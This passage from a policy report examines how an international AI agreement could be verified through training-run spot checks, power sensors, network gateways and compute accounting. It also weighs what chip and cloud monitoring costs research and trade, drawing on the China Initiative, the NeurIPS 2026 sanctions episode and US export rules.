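1. The operator saves snapshots of the weights during training and records which data it used between them.
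2. It calculates a hash of each snapshot and gives it to the verifier. A hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the snapshot, but it doesn't reveal the contents.
3. The verifier later picks some snapshots at random, and the operator sends those and the matching data to a data centre that both sides trust.
4. Computers there repeat the training from each chosen snapshot to the next and report whether the results match.

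As with inspections of exported chips, checking a random sample of records is enough. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator that has falsified 0.1 per cent of its records.

Matching the results is difficult. Two honest training runs from different random starting points end with different weights, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, so a verifier can't simply repeat a whole run and compare. Short stretches of training from a fixed snapshot are repeatable except for rounding, which differs between chips. In one calculation described in *Hawkeye* (2026), one Nvidia chip gives 0 and another gives 0.0020. When a finished model answers questions, even the number of requests a server handles at once can change the rounding. According to *DiFR* (2025),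 software can remove much of this variation if the model, program and chip stay the same. Otherwise the verifier has to accept small differences, and a dishonest operator might be able to hide something within them.

The verifier also has to know that the operator has declared all its work. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and can explain 6.9 million of them. At half their top 8-bit speed, the chips could do about 1.07 × 10^24 operations in the remaining 300,000 hours. That is just over the draft agreement's limit, so explaining 96 per cent of the chip-hours would not be enough to prove compliance.

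Sensors could help detect hidden training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 GPU and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. He gave the detection software only examples of permitted work, which were running a model and sitting idle, and had it flag anything different. It caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, some only five seconds long, in a median of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

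This is encouraging, given Scher and Thiergart's doubts about power measurements. But Kimpson tested one chip and a model thousands of times smaller than today's leading ones, and nobody adjusted the hidden training to evade his detector. One false alarm per 8.8 hours would mean about 27,000 a day in a data centre with 10,000 chips and a sensor on each. That rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm, but even a tenth of it would leave inspectors with about 2,700 false alarms a day to check.

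The method also depends on the first recording containing only permitted work. When Kimpson mixed a little training into the examples of permitted work, the software could later miss hidden training. An inspector would therefore have to be sure what the chip was doing on the day of the recording, which is what the sensor is supposed to establish. Software that learns from examples of forbidden work avoids this problem, but it can miss training disguised in ways it hasn't seen. In two other 2026 tests that Kimpson cites, such software was 97 or 98 per cent accurate but detected as little as 43 per cent of this disguised training.

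A secure processor could also sit beside each AI chip, save snapshots of its memory and compare them with the declared work. Both would be inside a case that destroys the chip if somebody opens it. Scher and Thiergart, who describe this design, thought one version could be ready for existing chips within two years. The US and China would struggle to agree on who should make the processor, because each would distrust one made by the other.

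Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid relying on a processor that both sides trust. They would pass all data entering or leaving a data centre through a gateway, which would send the verifier hashes of the data and remove places where somebody could hide a message. Passive optical splitters would copy the light in the cables so that each side could check the signals with its own equipment. The operator would store the original data for later spot checks. The operator could still do secret work inside the building, but would find it hard to send the results out through the monitored cables. The design assumes that guards or cameras can rule out any other connection. The system is still only a design, but they think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

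The largest gap is probably the lack of a data centre that both sides trust, because the spot checks in both schemes depend on one. Baker and colleagues list it among the things that still need to be built. They describe six largely independent kinds of check: features in the chips, taps on the network, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. States could start using the last three with little preparation. Baker and colleagues write that the technical checks will probably remain open to evasion until research makes substantial progress.

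### The argument from delay

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether they want to. A government that refuses inspections now can accept them later, but in the meantime untracked chips accumulate and better algorithms let developers build equally capable AI with fewer chips. He considers the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse and progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse, since researchers won't forget more efficient training methods.

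Estimates suggest that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft agreement permits, would need about two years to train a model with 10^24 operations. If the requirement falls threefold each year, then two years from now the same cluster could train an equally able model in about 81 days. If it falls sixtyfold, the cluster could do so one year from now in about 12 days. This is why the draft agreement also restricts some AI research, which makes it much more intrusive than a treaty that covers only hardware.

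The argument about accumulating chips is less certain. AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, and Belfield points out that a stockpile soon falls behind newer chips. If states tracked new chips properly, the untracked stock would gradually matter less. But better algorithms make old chips more useful, and nobody knows which effect will be stronger. Either way, tracking new chips early reduces the number that inspectors would later have to find.

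Barnett wants governments to locate existing chips, keep chip production concentrated and exchange information about large data centres, but he doesn't ask for an immediate halt. He also suggests renting computing power to small buyers instead of selling them chips. That would keep the hardware in a few known buildings, but it would also create more cases like the Malaysian one.

He concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and he sees this as a reason to act early. The same reasoning would have supported acting early five years ago, so it justifies modest steps better than demanding ones.

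One part of the draft agreement already looks dated. It allows people to keep running existing models, partly because in August 2025 these didn't seem able to contribute much to AI research. AI companies now use models for a growing share of their research, so inspectors would have to monitor how models are run as well as how they are trained, which Scher and his co-authors expected to be harder.

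### Objections

The most obvious objection is that the US and China don't trust each other enough, and each would assume the other was hiding chips. Barnett replies that the US and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite deep distrust. This shows that distrust alone doesn't rule out inspections. But both sides had missiles they could count, and a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance much, whereas a few thousand hidden chips might be enough to train a banned model.

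States may refuse to open military and intelligence sites, which makes monitoring even harder. The draft agreement would allow more automatic checks and fewer foreign visitors at these sites. This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves the weakest checks where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

The burdens would also be unequal. Only the US and China would start with seats on the draft agreement's council, while other states would open their data centres without having a veto. The US would also give up its lead in AI. Belfield expects his own plan to face an old complaint about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it lets only some states have a dangerous technology. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many advanced chips, might resent having to ask for them. Belfield replies that existing export controls already restrict sales, and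 that under his plan a country would at least know how to qualify.

No major government has shown that it wants such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges this and offers a staged version that begins with confidence-building and transparency. States could, for instance, exchange the locations of their largest data centres, as the US and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their missile sites. Satellites can already find most of those data centres, so neither side would reveal much, and each could check the other's list against its own images.

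## What monitoring costs research and trade

Two governments would give up little by exchanging the locations of data centres already visible from space. Companies, universities and individual scientists can lose much more when a government monitors them, and most of them have done nothing wrong.

Estimates of these losses usually combine those caused by monitoring with those caused by restrictions. If BIS refuses the Malaysian data centre a licence to serve its Shanghai tenant, the lost rent is due to a restriction. If BIS would allow the lease but the tenant leaves to avoid naming its owners, the lost rent is due to monitoring. To measure the two separately, a researcher would need a country that introduced one without the other. The United States introduced both at about the same time. From 2018 it investigated scientists' links with China, restricted student visas and blacklisted Chinese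 technology companies, and then the pandemic closed borders.

### What researchers may share

American policy on open research still rests on NSDD-189, a directive that President Reagan issued in 1985. Under it, the results of fundamental research stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If the government needs to keep some of this research secret, it is supposed to classify it.

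BIS's regulations contain a similar exemption for technology that comes out of fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. A laboratory loses the exemption if it accepts limits on publication for commercial or security reasons.

Without the exemption, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, even in conversation, counts as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A professor in Texas who shows a Chinese doctoral student the controlled design files of an AI chip has exported them to China. But if the two invent a better way to train models and plan to publish it, the exemption applies and they need no licence.

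The exemption covers knowledge but not equipment, so a university that ships H100s to a partner abroad has to follow the same rules as a company. But most academic AI research ends in a published paper, so the export rules should restrict it very little. Many scientists have still become more cautious than the rules require.

### Scientists after the China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the initiative mostly targeted academic scientists of Chinese origin, most prominently for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions on grant applications. The department openly investigated about 150 academics and prosecuted two dozen. One was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, whose laboratory closed after his arrest in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped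 all the charges a year later.

The Initiative is a fairly good case for studying the downsides of monitoring, because the links themselves were generally legal and the alleged offence was leaving them off a form.

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65 per cent worried about collaborating with China and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the US. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for them. Of the 445 people who intended to avoid federal grants, 84 per cent feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, and 66 per cent feared coming under suspicion for their Chinese collaborations.

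The percentages are probably too high. The respondents were volunteers rather than a random sample, and Xie and colleagues warn that the likely biases exaggerate the Initiative's effect. The government was also not the only cause of fear, since about as many respondents were worried by anti-Asian violence as by federal investigations.

Funding records don't depend on who chooses to answer a survey. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) followed 6,926 scientists in the US who had written at least three papers with Chinese co-authors between 2009 and 2013, and compared them with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. After 2019 the first group received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year, relative to the second. By the end of 2021, 8 per cent of the first group had stopped publishing,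 compared with 5 per cent of the second.

Some scientists protected themselves by changing topic. In less sensitive fields, those who moved further from their old work lost less money. But in the fields with the highest drop-out rates, which include electronics and digital hardware, those who changed topic lost even more.

These figures don't show whether agencies rejected more applications or scientists sent in fewer, because the data include only awarded grants. The survey suggests that some of the fall came from scientists not applying. The pandemic may also have hurt the first group more, since China kept its borders closed until 2023. Both studies cover science and engineering in general, so neither measures how much AI research the United States lost.

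### Collaboration in AI

Joint AI research between the United States and China grew until about 2019. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 and describe the period since 2022 as one of "strategic bifurcation". In machine learning, the share of international papers fell from 2020 to 2024, which *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links to fewer joint papers between the two countries.

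The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) found a similar turn across 74 critical technologies. Kan and Meghjani report in *US-China tension fuels decoupling in tech research, study shows* that American researchers now take part in a quarter of China's international collaborations. A decade ago the share was over half. The intensity of collaboration, meaning joint papers as a share of all papers, has fallen back to its 2005 level. Part of that fall comes from growth in total output. If two countries write 100 joint papers a year while their total output doubles, the intensity halves even though they collaborate as much as before. China's share of world research output has grown from 13 per cent to nearly 40 per cent since 2005. But ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* also shows that the volume of joint work began to fall in 2019, so growth in output can't explain all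 of the decline.

The recent change is much smaller at NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences. In *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, Knight counted 141 papers with authors from both American and Chinese institutions, or 2.7 per cent. The 2024 figure was 134 of 4,497, or 3.0 per cent, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Both counts are from well after the 2019 peak, so they suggest only that collaboration at the top of the field was not collapsing from one year to the next.

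Most Chinese AI researchers who had already settled in the US have also stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 who were at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. The ten included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI. The share of researchers who have thought about leaving, which was 61 per cent among university researchers in the survey, is evidently a poor guide to how many go.

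The study leaves out people who never came to the US. Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that more talented Chinese researchers now stay at home, and *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the US. American suspicion may have contributed to this. Chinese universities and companies also contributed because they can now offer work at the frontier, and nobody has separated the two effects.

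### Four days at NeurIPS

On 23 March 2026, the organisers of NeurIPS published a handbook that linked to a US government sanctions database. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), this implied that the conference would accept no papers from the dozens of Chinese organisations listed there, including Huawei and SenseTime, or from their collaborators.

Four days later the organisers reversed the policy. NeurIPS (2026) explains that the database covers many more restrictions than the conference has to follow, and blames a miscommunication with its lawyers. By then China's main federation of scientists had announced a boycott or was about to, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. The federation has since said it won't count papers at NeurIPS 2026 when it assesses scientists' work. Some Chinese researchers decided not to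 submit because they feared it would harm their careers at home.

American law hadn't required the ban. The organisers had linked to the wrong list by mistake, and the damage outlasted the correction, partly because of how the Chinese federation chose to respond. A computer scientist at an American public university told The Wire China that "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". Official estimates will not include this kind of harm.

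### What compliance costs companies

Official estimates mostly count staff time. The Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud providers identify their foreign customers, and estimated its total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year (Federal Register, 2024). The top of that range is more than 600 times the bottom, largely because the department didn't know how many companies the rule would cover. The department never finalised the rule, so nobody has been able to check the estimate.

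The department expected a provider to spend 20 minutes identifying each customer and about two weeks of a manager's time designing the system. The design work would burden mainly small firms and would hardly affect the four large companies that dominate the market. Two weeks is 80 hours, which comes to 96 minutes per customer for a firm with 50 foreign customers and under six seconds for one with 50,000.

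The department refused to exempt small firms because attackers could move to them. That is a sound security argument, but without an exemption the rule would have favoured the biggest providers. Small firms also have less help with existing rules. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) says that the department now stresses enforcement and engages less with industry.

The companies that would have had to comply objected strongly. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure firms, told the department that the rule had "fatal flaws" and would harm users' privacy and ultimately national security. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) makes the better point that the government had published too little about the threat for anyone to weigh it against the cost, although technology companies help fund that think tank too. The department admitted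 that it lacked the data to put a value on the benefits.

Officials who want a rule adopted also have an interest in low estimates. BIS expects its January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China to bring in 100 more licence applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, according to the Federal Register (2026). That is 17 minutes per application, which is enough time to fill in a form but not to gather the evidence the rule requires.

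Location tests look cheap by comparison. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If the network covers a million chips, the top figure comes to $12.50 per chip a year, while an AI chip can cost $30,000. Lawyers, audits and investigations of failed tests would add to this, perhaps more than the servers themselves cost. A draft of the Chip Security Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the Commerce Department to analyse such costs.

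### Lost sales

The largest published losses come from blocked sales. In May 2025 Nvidia told investors that a new licence requirement for the H20 had led to a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of chips that quarter. Nvidia was campaigning against the controls, but a company that misleads its investors can face penalties, so these figures deserve more trust than a lobbying paper. They don't measure the cost of tracking, though, because the government stopped these sales while buyers still wanted the chips.

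No comparable figures exist for customers who left because of monitoring. CSIS argues that tracking would drive buyers towards suppliers they see as more neutral, citing two parallels. In the 1990s, American officials promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose keys the government would hold, and European and Asian firms began selling alternatives. More recently, Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter, partly because the United States controls its software. In both cases buyers feared that Washington could read their messages or limit their equipment. A ping would not let it do either, though foreign buyers may not believe that.

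American firms would probably lose few sales to a tracking rule at first, because few Chinese chips are available for export and no European company sells a close substitute for Nvidia's best chips in large numbers. The risk is greater over ten years, since a government that distrusts American chips can fund its own industry. CSIS says Beijing has already used export controls to justify investment in the chip makers Biren and Moore Threads. But those controls blocked sales rather than tracking them, and China would probably have wanted its own chips anyway.

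| Figure | What it covers | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| $270,672 to $171.7 million a year | Identifying foreign cloud customers | The Commerce Department, which proposed the rule |
| 28.3 hours a year | Extra paperwork for H200 licences | BIS, which wrote the rule |
| Under $214 million a year | Answering requests for information under the Chip Security Act, for firms that need no licence | The Congressional Budget Office, which has no stake |
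| $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | Landmark servers for location tests | CSIS, which doubts that the tests would work |
| $4.5 billion in one quarter | Unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments | Nvidia, which opposed the controls |

### What customers and host countries disclose

Under the 2024 proposal, a foreign customer would have had to give its cloud provider a name, an address, the names of its ultimate owners, payment details, an email address and a telephone number. The provider would also have had to record the IP address, date and time of each log-in. It would have had to keep all this for at least two years after the account closed.

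The provider would have kept most of the file, apart from the reports on large training runs. The proposal barred providers from passing records to third parties unless the law allowed it, a large exception that could cover court orders and lawful demands from other agencies. Log-in records collected to catch hackers would also show when a researcher works and which country she is visiting. The provider may also be a competitor, since several large cloud companies sell their own AI models.

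Buyers of H200s in China have to reveal more, and to a rival government. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users connected with China, Russia and six other places, and describe the buyer's physical security. Officials need the security description to judge whether an unauthorised user could get in, but an intelligence service would also find it useful for breaking in. If the buyer rents out the chips, it must also promise not to transfer weights trained on them to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. That promise goes beyond monitoring because it limits what the buyer can do with its own product.

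If the US required a register of exported chips and their users, American officials could know more about the tenants of Malaysian data centres than Malaysia's own government does, and could use the list in a trade negotiation. Host governments have shown that they care how the US controls AI exports. Morrison Foerster notes that America's partners and allies, along with industry, protested against the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS formally rescinded most of that rule in November 2026, including its entry for model weights.

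### Whether monitoring can increase trade

Supporters of monitoring argue that it can earn exporters more in extra sales than it costs them in paperwork, because a government that can see where chips go can approve sales that it would otherwise refuse.

A simple calculation shows when this works. Let B be the benefit of a sale, H the harm if the buyer diverts the chips, and p the chance that it does. The government should approve the sale if:

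p × H < B

Suppose the harm is ten times the benefit, so the government approves only when p is below 10 per cent. There are 100 possible buyers, and a check catches 75 per cent of the diverters but also flags 10 per cent of the honest buyers.

| | 20 of 100 buyers would divert | 5 of 100 buyers would divert |
|---|---|---|
| Sales approved without the check | 0 | 100 |
| Sales approved with the check | 77 | 87 |

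The check increases trade if the government distrusts buyers, because only about 6 per cent of those who pass are diverters, but it reduces trade if the government already trusts them. So the argument depends on governments refusing sales mainly because they are unsure about the buyer. Some American policy fits this assumption. In 2024 BIS created an authorisation that makes it easier to supply data centres it has vetted as "trusted end users". The H200 rule replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exporters who provide the information described above.

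But governments also refuse sales to buyers they understand well. The H200 rule keeps the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' sites outside China, however much they disclose. Washington had other reasons to relax the policy, including a 25 per cent tariff on the chips, so it may have required the new checks without relaxing the policy because of them. The November 2026 rule accepts reports in place of licences in five countries, but only for American companies, which the government already trusts for another reason.

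The check also has to provide the information the official needs. A location test can reassure an official worried about smuggling, but not one worried about who is renting the computing power. The buyer's list of remote users addresses that second worry directly, but the buyer supplies the list, and one who plans to cheat will leave out any users who would raise concern.

Finally, monitoring can increase trade only if the government uses what it learns to approve sales. BIS expects more applications under the H200 rule because companies are more likely to apply when refusal isn't the default, but it may not approve them. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to increase the number of licences that BIS denies. That prediction and the supporters' argument can both be right, because the Act would apply both to countries where BIS already approves most sales and to countries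 where it doesn't. In the first group, better information will mainly give BIS reasons to refuse some sales.

### Cheaper designs

Suppose a university in Hanoi rents 64 H100s in Singapore for 90 days (138,240 chip-hours) to train a model that forecasts typhoons. A rule requiring the data centre to report every foreign customer would give a monitor the university's name, the dates and the number of chips. Each way of reducing the burden on research and trade would leave the monitor with less of this information.

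| Design | What the monitor learns about the university | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold | Nothing | Small users, and large ones that split their orders |
| Totals only | That Vietnamese customers used a certain number of chip-hours | Names, so nobody can follow up |
| Independent custodian | Nothing, unless a set condition opens the file | Speed, and freedom to search |
| Time limit on records | Everything, until deletion | Evidence in cases that start late |
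| Academic exemption | At most that it is a university | Military work at universities |

**Thresholds.** The university's 64 chips come to about 1 million TPP, a twelfth of the limit that BIS set in November for Chinese customers. A similar limit for everyone would spare nearly all academic users, but it would miss a customer that rents 750 chips from each of four providers, because each rental would fall just below the limit.

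A provider could report total chip-hours by country and type of customer. This would be enough to estimate national computing power, which now involves guessing how many chips are rented. But a total can still reveal one customer's use. If a university in Hanoi is the provider's only Vietnamese client, the total for Vietnam shows exactly how much the university used. Providers would need to merge small groups, as Anthropic does with its minimum cluster sizes, so the smallest countries would not have separate figures.

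An independent custodian could hold the detailed records of many providers and release a customer's name only under agreed conditions, such as when that customer's combined rentals pass a limit. This would catch a customer who splits rentals among four providers, which a per-provider threshold or aggregate totals would miss, without telling a government about a university in Hanoi that stays under the limit. Providers would have to identify customers in the same way so that the custodian could match their records. The custodian would also hold valuable data in one place for hackers to attack, and states would have to agree on who runs it.

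The 2024 proposal would have required providers to keep records for at least two years, so they could have kept them indefinitely. A duty to delete records after a set period would protect customers better, but the period would have to allow for slow investigations. Singapore's first charges in the Aperia case came about 15 months after the earliest alleged lie, by which time a 12-month limit would have erased about the first three months of records. The rule would also need a way to pause deletion once an investigation starts.

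Academic exemptions follow the spirit of NSDD-189 and would reduce paperwork for people who publish their results anyway. But being a university is a poor guide to purpose. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which bought and rented H200s, has military links. An exemption could exclude blacklisted institutions, but then someone would have to check each university against a blacklist, and the NeurIPS organisers showed how easy it is to pick the wrong list.

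Allies matter for all of these designs. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the customer checks in the 2024 proposal but wanted BIS to delay the reports on AI training until allies had adopted matching rules. Otherwise, a customer who dislikes the reports can rent from a provider in another country, so the American provider loses the business and the monitor has no record of the training.

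A threshold would help the university in Hanoi almost as much as an academic exemption would, without requiring officials to decide which universities are really academic. It would also exempt the Shanghai company's 500 chips if they are H100s, whatever the company is using them for.
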